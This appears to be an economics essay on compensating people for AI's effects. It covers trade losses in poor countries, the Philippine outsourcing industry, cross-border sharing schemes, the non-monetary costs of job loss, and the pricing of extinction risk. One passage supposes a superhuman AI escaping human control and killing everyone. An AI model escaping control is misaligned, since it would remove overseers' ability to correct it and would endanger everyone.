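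The country's terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) have worsened, so the same work buys 11 percent less from abroad. Workers lose only if capital is fairly scarce, which for a small rise in α means that K ÷ L is below e^(1/(1−α)), or about 5.3 when α is 0.4. Above that level, the growth in output outweighs the fall in labour's share. Korinek and Stiglitz find a similar result for countries that export oil or minerals, if AI helps other countries use less of them.

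Clothing factories and other labour-intensive manufacturers are obviously at risk, and much of East Asia escaped poverty by exporting such goods. Korinek and Stiglitz cite an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that rich countries' limits on immigration increase this risk. The limits keep wages high, so companies have more reason to invent machines that replace unskilled workers. Once a machine exists, its makers can sell it cheaply in countries where labour is plentiful.

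Korinek and Stiglitz recommend that poor countries stop relying on factory exports alone. Governments could favour technologies that need workers, give farmers better advice, and hire people to build infrastructure or provide health care. Exporting services could help too, but work that a company can send abroad is often easy to automate, and tourism is less exposed to that risk.

Remittances, the money migrants send home, could rise or fall. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, builders' pay in the United States rises by a third. A Filipino builder there who would have sent home $9,000 a year could then send $12,000. But a Filipino accountant who lost her job might send nothing, and Americans who lost theirs might compete for the builder's job or demand tighter immigration limits.

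### A simulation of 17 regions

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) uses a model of 17 regions that together contain over 150 countries. In its main scenario, automation speeds up and labour's share of American income falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would. By 2050, American GDP is more than 70 percent higher than it would be without the faster automation, but world GDP is almost the same.

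The new technology needs a lot of capital, so firms adopt it only where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. American firms adopt it immediately and compete for the world's savings. People also save less, because they expect to be richer later. Interest rates rise, and investors take money out of countries that haven't adopted the technology. Chinese firms don't adopt the most advanced version until 2046, and India and Africa catch up with rich countries more slowly. In more extreme scenarios, Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa can't afford their planned welfare payments for a time.

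If America would otherwise have produced a fifth of world output, a 70 percent increase there would add 14 percent to the world total. World output would stay the same only if the other regions together produced 17.5 percent less. In that case there would be no surplus to share in 2050, although world output rises later in the century. GDP leaves out one benefit to poorer countries, the higher interest their savers can earn by investing in America.

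The International Monetary Fund is more hopeful about the next ten years. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, writes that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over that period. World output would then be about 5 percent higher after ten years, or $6 trillion a year based on today's output. But she has also warned that poorer countries are the most likely to miss out, according to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026).

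Benzell and Ye's results depend on AI being an expensive way to produce things. But a chatbot on a phone needs little local capital, and the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. A delay until the 2040s therefore looks unlikely for simple uses of AI, though automating a factory is much harder.

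### If the Philippines lost a third of its outsourcing work

The Philippine outsourcing industry answers calls, processes claims and keeps accounts for foreign companies, about two thirds of them in North America. It employed 1.89 million people and earned $40.3 billion in 2025, according to the industry association IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026). That revenue equaled about 8 percent of Philippine GDP, which was about 28 trillion pesos, or roughly $490 billion, based on official statistics in Newsbytes.PH's *PH digital economy grows to ₱2.74T, accounts for 9.8% of GDP* (2026). AMRO, which monitors Asian economies, puts the industry's share of employment at 3.8 percent in 2024 and its share of services exports at about 64 percent.

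| | Whole industry | A third of it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1.89 million | 630,000 |
| Share of all jobs | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Yearly revenue | $40.3 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Revenue compared with GDP | 8.2% | 2.7% |
| Pay, if workers receive half of revenue | $20.2 billion | $6.7 billion |

If a third of the work disappeared and none of the workers found other jobs, replacing their pay would cost $6.7 billion a year. If they all found jobs at half their old pay, it would cost half as much. Replacing the full $13.4 billion of lost revenue would be too generous, because some of it goes to foreign owners and some pays for things the industry would no longer buy. But $6.7 billion would not cover the losses of landlords and café owners who depend on these workers. The country would also earn fewer dollars, which could weaken the peso and make imported fuel and food more expensive for everyone.

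The $6.7 billion in lost pay is about 1.4 percent of Philippine GDP but only 0.02 percent of American GDP. If AI did the work for a fifth of what the workers cost, the industry's clients would save $10.7 billion, more than enough to cover the lost pay. If AI cost half as much as the workers, the clients would save $6.7 billion, and full compensation would take all of it.

Employment in Philippine contact centres and related services was still growing in 2025, by 3.7 percent, the economist JC Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But he points out that hiring might have been stronger without AI. He cites a study in which AI help let customer support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, companies would need 13 percent fewer workers, or about 220,000 fewer in the Philippine industry. They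 would hire more people only if lower costs brought in enough new business.

The Philippine outsourcing industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028. It now expects to employ between 1.85 and 2.14 million (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Employment grew by about 5.7 percent a year from 2016 to 2025, and at that rate it would reach 2.23 million in 2028. If that growth would have continued without AI, the industry will be 90,000 to 380,000 jobs short. Most of the people affected might be graduates who never got a job there. AI wouldn't be the only cause, because American politicians are also trying to bring call centres back to the United States.

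### Ways to share the gains across borders

**Taxing profits where the users are** would give the Philippines income that does not depend on charity. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing a company's worldwide profits between countries by a formula. The choice of formula matters a great deal. Suppose AI companies make $500 billion a year in profit, and Filipinos are 1.5 percent of their users but account for 0.3 percent of their sales. At a 25 percent tax rate, the Philippines would collect about $1.9 billion if the formula counted users and $375 million if it counted sales.

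Neither formula accounts for where jobs are lost. When an insurer replaces Liza with AI, the AI company makes its sale in America, but the job is lost in the Philippines. The Philippines can't just raise its ordinary corporate tax to make up for this. In Benzell and Ye's model, if one country raises that tax alone, AI businesses leave and everyone there ends up worse off. A tax based on where customers live is harder for businesses to avoid by moving.

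Governments have tried to agree on something similar. In 2021, more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals, and the OECD later estimated that it could raise up to $192 billion a year. The tax mostly benefits countries where companies have their headquarters or book their profits, and in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. A companion plan would have let countries tax some of the profits that multinationals make from customers there. The OECD expected it to raise $17 billion to $32 billion a year, but it never took effect.

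**Lower AI prices for poor countries** don't require a treaty. Korinek argues that an AI lab can help people in poor countries by charging them less, and that this can also be profitable. Suppose a subscription costs $2 a month to provide. If a million Filipinos would pay $20 and 20 million would pay $4, the company profits by $18 million a month at $20 and $40 million at $4. It only has to stop customers in rich countries from buying at the Philippine price.

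Korinek and Stiglitz point out that drug companies already sell some life-saving medicines to the poorest countries at steep discounts. They propose letting poor countries use inventions before the patents expire, since inventors earn most of their money in rich countries. But the patent proposal may help little with AI, because companies can keep their algorithms secret.

Low prices also don't help when supply is short. COVAX, the programme that bought Covid vaccines for poorer countries, had $9.6 billion in pledges by June 2021 and aimed to deliver 2 billion doses that year. It didn't deliver its billionth until January 2022, partly because rich countries had bought so much of the early supply. If computing power is scarce, customers paying $4 a month could be served last.

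**A global fund** could send cash to Liza, but the precedents are poor. Rich countries accepted a United Nations target in 1970 to give 0.7 percent of national income in aid. In 2024 they gave 0.33 percent, or $212 billion, and only four of the main donors reached the target. Governments agreed to create a climate loss-and-damage fund in 2022. By 2025 donors had pledged a little under $800 million to it and paid roughly half of that. Even if they paid every dollar they pledged, the fund would cover less than a fifth of one year's lost pay in the Philippine example.

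| Precedent | What governments promised or expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aid target | 0.7% of national income, about $450 billion in 2024 | 0.33%, or $212 billion |
| Global minimum tax | Up to $192 billion a year | Many countries adopted it, but American multinationals are exempt from the main rules |
| COVAX | 2 billion doses in 2021, with $9.6 billion pledged by June | Under 1 billion in 2021, and nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 |
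| Loss-and-damage fund | A little under $800 million | Roughly half paid in by 2025 |

A company's windfall clause could pay people abroad without waiting for governments, if any company signed one.

**Shares in AI companies** would pay out without depending on donors each year. But at a 5 percent return, the Philippines would need $134 billion in shares, over a quarter of its GDP, to replace $6.7 billion a year. It could buy a smaller stake as partial insurance, since the shares might rise in value if AI took over the outsourcing work.

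Rich countries could instead share what they own. Korinek and Stiglitz say they would welcome a "universal" basic income that really covered everyone in the world. If Sanders's proposed fund paid its $350 billion a year to all 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43. The Philippines would receive almost $5 billion in total, but each American's payment would fall from $1,030 to $43, which American voters would be unlikely to accept.

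Of these routes, lower prices are the most likely to happen, because companies can profit from them, but they are also the least likely to replace Liza's pay.

### Would cheap access be enough?

The best argument for relying on cheap access is that far more people need expertise than work in jobs AI threatens. If AI cost Filipino workers $6.7 billion a year, that would be about $58 for each of the country's 115 million people, or 16 cents a day. The country as a whole would gain if cheap AI were worth more than that to the average Filipino. A correct diagnosis or a good maths lesson could be worth much more, especially where doctors and teachers are scarce.

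The World Bank makes a similar case for "small AI", cheap tools that can work through text messages and basic phones. It says AI is already speeding up medical screening, helping teachers write better lessons and giving farmers more accurate weather forecasts. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, less than a third of the rate in rich countries (Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026)). AI could make workers in another 16.2 percent of jobs meaningfully more productive, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026).

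The losses may come before the gains. The World Bank and the International Labour Organization studied 135 countries and found that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while those it could help often lack a reliable connection, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026). For example, if 45 of 1,000 workers each lost $3,000 a year and 162 each gained $1,000, the gains would total $162,000 and the losses $135,000. If only half of those 162 could get online, the gains would fall to $81,000 and the losses would stay the same.

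Trials in Kenya show why it matters what researchers measure. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI assistant on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, but their patients weren't significantly more likely to report feeling better. In another trial, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser. The adviser made no difference on average, because businesses that had been doing well improved while struggling ones did worse.

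Researchers could get better evidence by giving cheap AI to randomly chosen districts a few years before others and comparing deaths, test scores, farm incomes and household spending. They would also have to follow people like Liza. If AI is worth $100 a year to the average Filipino, the country gains more than it loses, but she is still $9,900 a year worse off. To compensate her, the Philippine government would have to raise money from people who had gained better lessons and diagnoses rather than taxable cash.

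## Losses that money may not repair

Replacing Daniel's lost pay would take up to $250,000, but his job handling insurance claims also filled his day and made him someone his family relied on. Economists put a price on such benefits by asking what payment would leave him exactly as well off as before. If he would be as content with $75,000 a year and no job as he was with $60,000 and the job, the job was worth $15,000 a year to him beyond its pay. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) defines the value of any loss this way, as the smallest payment the person would consider full compensation.

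Sometimes no payment is large enough, because each extra dollar adds less to well-being than the one before. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies the dangers of AI with a formula that has this property. At one of its settings, well-being is

u = 7 − 1 ÷ c

where c is what a person spends each year, as a multiple of the American average. Someone who spends the average has a well-being of 6, death counts as 0, and no fortune can raise anyone above 7. If losing a vocation costs this person 0.5, doubling their spending makes up for it. If it costs 0.9, they need ten times as much. If it costs 1 or more, no sum is enough.

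A loss that money can't compensate for isn't necessarily infinitely bad. Broome compares money to roses, which can't compensate anyone for a major loss either. We conclude from this that roses are a poor measure of such losses, not that the losses are infinite.

### What a job provides besides pay

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in the mass layoffs of the early and mid-1980s. In the year after the layoff, their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected, and twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted, a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less. The effect was small for men close to retirement age.

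Suppose 4 in every 1,000 people like Daniel die in a normal year. If AI displaced a million of them and the Pennsylvania figures applied to them, an extra 2,000 to 4,000 would die in the first year.

Money might prevent many of the later deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter use the relationship between earnings and death rates to estimate that lower average earnings could explain 50 to 75 percent of the long-run increase in death rates, and less stable earnings another 20 to 25 percent. They caution that this doesn't prove low earnings cause the deaths, but they cite a study of Swedish lottery winners that suggests extra income improves health. The money would have to arrive early and regularly, since a settlement paid five years later would be too late for those who had already died.

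Pennsylvania may also be an unusually bad case, because the recession there was severe and American workers can lose their health insurance with their jobs. In Sweden, men whose workplaces closed died at a higher rate for up to four years afterward, but a Finnish study found no such effect.

Money seems to do much less for how people feel about their lives. Winkelmann and Winkelmann followed working-age men in Germany and found that unemployment itself lowered their life satisfaction far more than the lost income did. Knabe and Rätzel (2011), in *Quantifying the psychological costs of unemployment*, think the usual method exaggerates this because it treats temporary and lasting changes in income alike. Their correction halves the estimated effect of unemployment itself, but that effect is still about twice that of the lost income. If unemployment cost Daniel $30,000 a year after benefits,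 he would need that money back plus another $60,000 a year to feel as satisfied as before. His income would then be $120,000, twice his old salary.

That price depends on how strongly reported satisfaction responds to income. If the response is weak, the price is very high, so the exact figure is less reliable than the finding that lost income is only part of the harm. The estimate applies only while Daniel is out of work, and most displaced workers eventually find another job.

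A randomised trial gives better evidence that the work itself matters. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive two months of part-time survey work, the same money without the work, or only a small fee. The work improved an index of mental well-being about four times as much as the cash alone. When the job ended, 69 percent of the workers were willing to do another week unpaid, and most of those turned down about $2.50 for an easier activity.

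These refugees had almost nothing else to do. The law barred them from formal jobs, and they spent about eight hours a day on leisure, including napping and sitting idle. An American with friends, hobbies and savings might miss work much less. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other places and kinds of work.

The best evidence that people do not need work in itself comes from retirement. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that unemployed Germans became much more satisfied when they retired, although they still had no job, while people who had worked until they retired stayed about as satisfied as before. VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* adds that the unemployed group's satisfaction returned to its level before they lost their last job.

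Their explanation is that society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job. If so, much of the harm comes from breaking a norm and should shrink if AI makes it normal not to work. IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness* supports this, noting that unemployment hurts more where few other people are unemployed. But norms change slowly. The first people to lose their jobs to AI would probably suffer most, because nearly everyone around them would still be working.

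### When one person's rise is another's fall

So far, Daniel's well-being has depended only on his own life. Broome's formula for compensation also assumes that nobody's well-being depends on anyone else's money. If people care about their rank, that assumption is wrong, and AI can leave someone worse off even while making them richer.

Suppose Joan, Omar and Kate earn 300, 200 and 100, and AI doubles all three incomes. Joan goes from 100 above the average to 200 above it, Kate goes from 100 below to 200 below, and Omar still earns the average.

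| | Joan | Omar | Kate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 300 (+100) | 200 (0) | 100 (−100) |
| After AI | 600 (+200) | 400 (0) | 200 (−200) |
| After Joan pays Kate 100 | 500 (+100) | 400 (0) | 300 (−100) |

If all three care only about these gaps, Kate is worse off after AI, although she can buy twice as much. Joan can pay her 100, which restores the original gaps. No payment can do better, because the gaps always add up to zero. AI can't produce a Pareto improvement among the three, however rich it makes them.

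Few people care only about rank. Suppose a person's well-being is their income plus twice the difference between their income and the average, which is negative for anyone below the average. AI doubles Kate's income but leaves her further below the average, so her well-being falls from −100 to −200. If Joan then pays her 100, all three end up 200 better off than before AI. Compensation works again, but Joan has to pay someone whose income has already doubled.

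One reply is that these preferences shouldn't count. If Kate is upset only because Joan is richer, that is envy, and few people would give up a cure for cancer to spare someone envy. This seems right for pure envy, but some complaints that look like envy are about other losses. If Joan outbids Kate for a flat near a good school, Kate has lost the flat, whatever she feels about Joan. Large gaps in wealth can also lead to gaps in political power. These are ordinary losses and should count. A government could reasonably leave the pain of merely having less than others out of the test, while admitting that Kate feels it.

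### Pricing a risk of death

Many AI researchers worry that an AI system much more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Nobody can compensate the dead, so applying a compensation test means asking beforehand what people would accept in return for the risk.

Broome thinks that pricing a death by what people would accept for a small risk of dying takes advantage of their ignorance about who will die. Suppose a project will kill one of a town's 10,000 residents, and a computer has put the victim's name in a sealed box. Each resident might accept $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death, so the project appears to cost $10 million. But if someone opened the box, the person named would refuse any sum. Opening the box doesn't change the project, so Broome concludes that no compensation test can approve it. Going ahead might still be right, for example if the project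 spared millions of people great suffering, but it wouldn't be a Pareto improvement.

Broome's objection applies directly to uses of AI that will almost certainly kill somebody, such as driverless lorries, even if they save more lives than they take. It is weaker against a risk of extinction, because it may be that nobody is killed, and if extinction does happen, it kills everyone.

Even beforehand, the payment rises much faster than the risk. *How to value a person's life* explains that money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. Under Jones's formula, a person with average spending would need the following amounts for life.

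| Chance of immediate death | Yearly spending needed to accept it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times today's |
| 5% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 3 times |
| 14% | 43 times |
| 14.3% or more | No amount is enough |

But AI might also help people live longer. To include this, Jones adds up well-being over the whole future. With the same formula, the total is

7 ÷ (d + m) − 1 ÷ (d + m + g)

where d is the rate at which the model discounts the future (1 percent), m is the share of people who die each year and g is the growth rate of consumption. Without AI, 1 percent die each year and consumption grows by 2 percent, so the total is 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04, or 325. Using AI is worthwhile if its total, multiplied by the chance of surviving its arrival, is higher than that.

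| Future | Total well-being | Highest risk of extinction worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | – |
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 29% |

If the risk is 10 percent, faster growth alone doesn't justify it, because 90 percent of 342 is only 308. If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the gamble is worth 412 and is the better choice in the model. Longer lives add so much value because, unlike extra income, they aren't limited by the ceiling of 7.

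### Who would take the gamble?

The 4.9 percent limit is for someone who spends the average. By the same formula, a person living on half the average should accept up to 10 percent for faster growth, and a person living on twice the average only 2.4 percent. Risk aversion affects the limit even more. If it is 3 instead of 2, meaning that extra money loses its value faster as spending rises, the limit for the average person drops to 1.9 percent. If extra money loses its value much more slowly, the limit rises to 35 percent.

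Age and health divide people further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die eventually. If people have 40 years left on average and AI medicine could extend that to 1,400, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent.

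A smaller gain shows the disagreement more clearly. Suppose a successful launch gives everyone 20 more years.

| Person | Years left without AI | Years left with AI | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 2 | 22 | 91% |
| Aged 80 | 8 | 28 | 71% |
| Aged 25 | 55 | 75 | 27% |
| Aged 25 and cautious | 55 | 75 | 14% |

The cautious 25-year-old considers a life twice as good only if it is four times as long. At a risk of 20 percent, everyone in the table except this person should want the launch. At 30 percent, both 25-year-olds should oppose it. The older people could promise the 25-year-olds money, but it would be worthless in the outcome they fear.

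Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, so waiting also leads to deaths. Under many of his assumptions, he favours developing AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the real system.

The Pareto test compares each person's outcome with the no-AI path. Someone killed by an early launch is therefore worse off, but someone who dies during the pause is not, because they would have died anyway. As a result, the test favours waiting until the risk is low enough for people who are young and cautious, even if an earlier launch would save more years of life in total. That is a serious objection to the test for terminally ill people, who may die during the pause.

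### People who never agreed to the risk

Daniel can receive a fair payment for his lost wages even if nobody asked him about AI. A risk of death is harder to compensate, because the right payment depends on what each person would accept, and some people would refuse any amount. A Pareto improvement therefore needs something close to everyone's consent.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) accepts that requiring everyone's consent is impractical, because one person could then stop any large project and most technological progress would end. Any weaker requirement exposes some people to a risk they haven't agreed to. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid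 majority of the world's population.

A majority vote would give the decision much more legitimacy, but it wouldn't meet the Pareto test. If 70 percent of the world agreed, nearly 2.5 billion people would still face a risk they had refused. Häggström also doubts that most people would trade even a 1 percent risk of extinction for a thousand-year life. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's calculations don't show what people want either. The calculations also leave out future generations, whom many people care about.

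Consenting to one AI launch doesn't mean consenting to later ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2 percent each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

### What policy can reduce

Governments can reduce the harm of losing a job by replacing income quickly, which may prevent some of the deaths that Sullivan and von Wachter linked to job loss. They can also keep applications simple, since IZA World of Labor warns that demanding procedures can overwhelm people already worn down by unemployment.

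Giving people a choice over work should help too. A displaced 62-year-old could take early retirement and escape the stigma of unemployment, while Daniel could choose between cash and a subsidised part-time job. It isn't clear that the job would help him if he knew AI could do it better. In the refugee trial, work seemed to help because participants felt more valuable to their families, and there was little sign that its usefulness to the community mattered.

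Slowing AI down would spare some older workers unemployment, because they would retire first. Where the danger is catastrophic, spending on safety reduces the chance that anyone dies, which compensation can't do. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even ignoring future generations. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, a little more than it would cost to replace the lost earnings of a million people like Daniel.

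Some losses would remain under any scheme. A fund can't compensate a man who died after losing his job, or restore a vocation that a translator wouldn't have sold at any price. It can't move Kate up the ranking without moving someone else down. Unless safety work removes the risk of catastrophe entirely, some people will have to live with a danger they would never have accepted.
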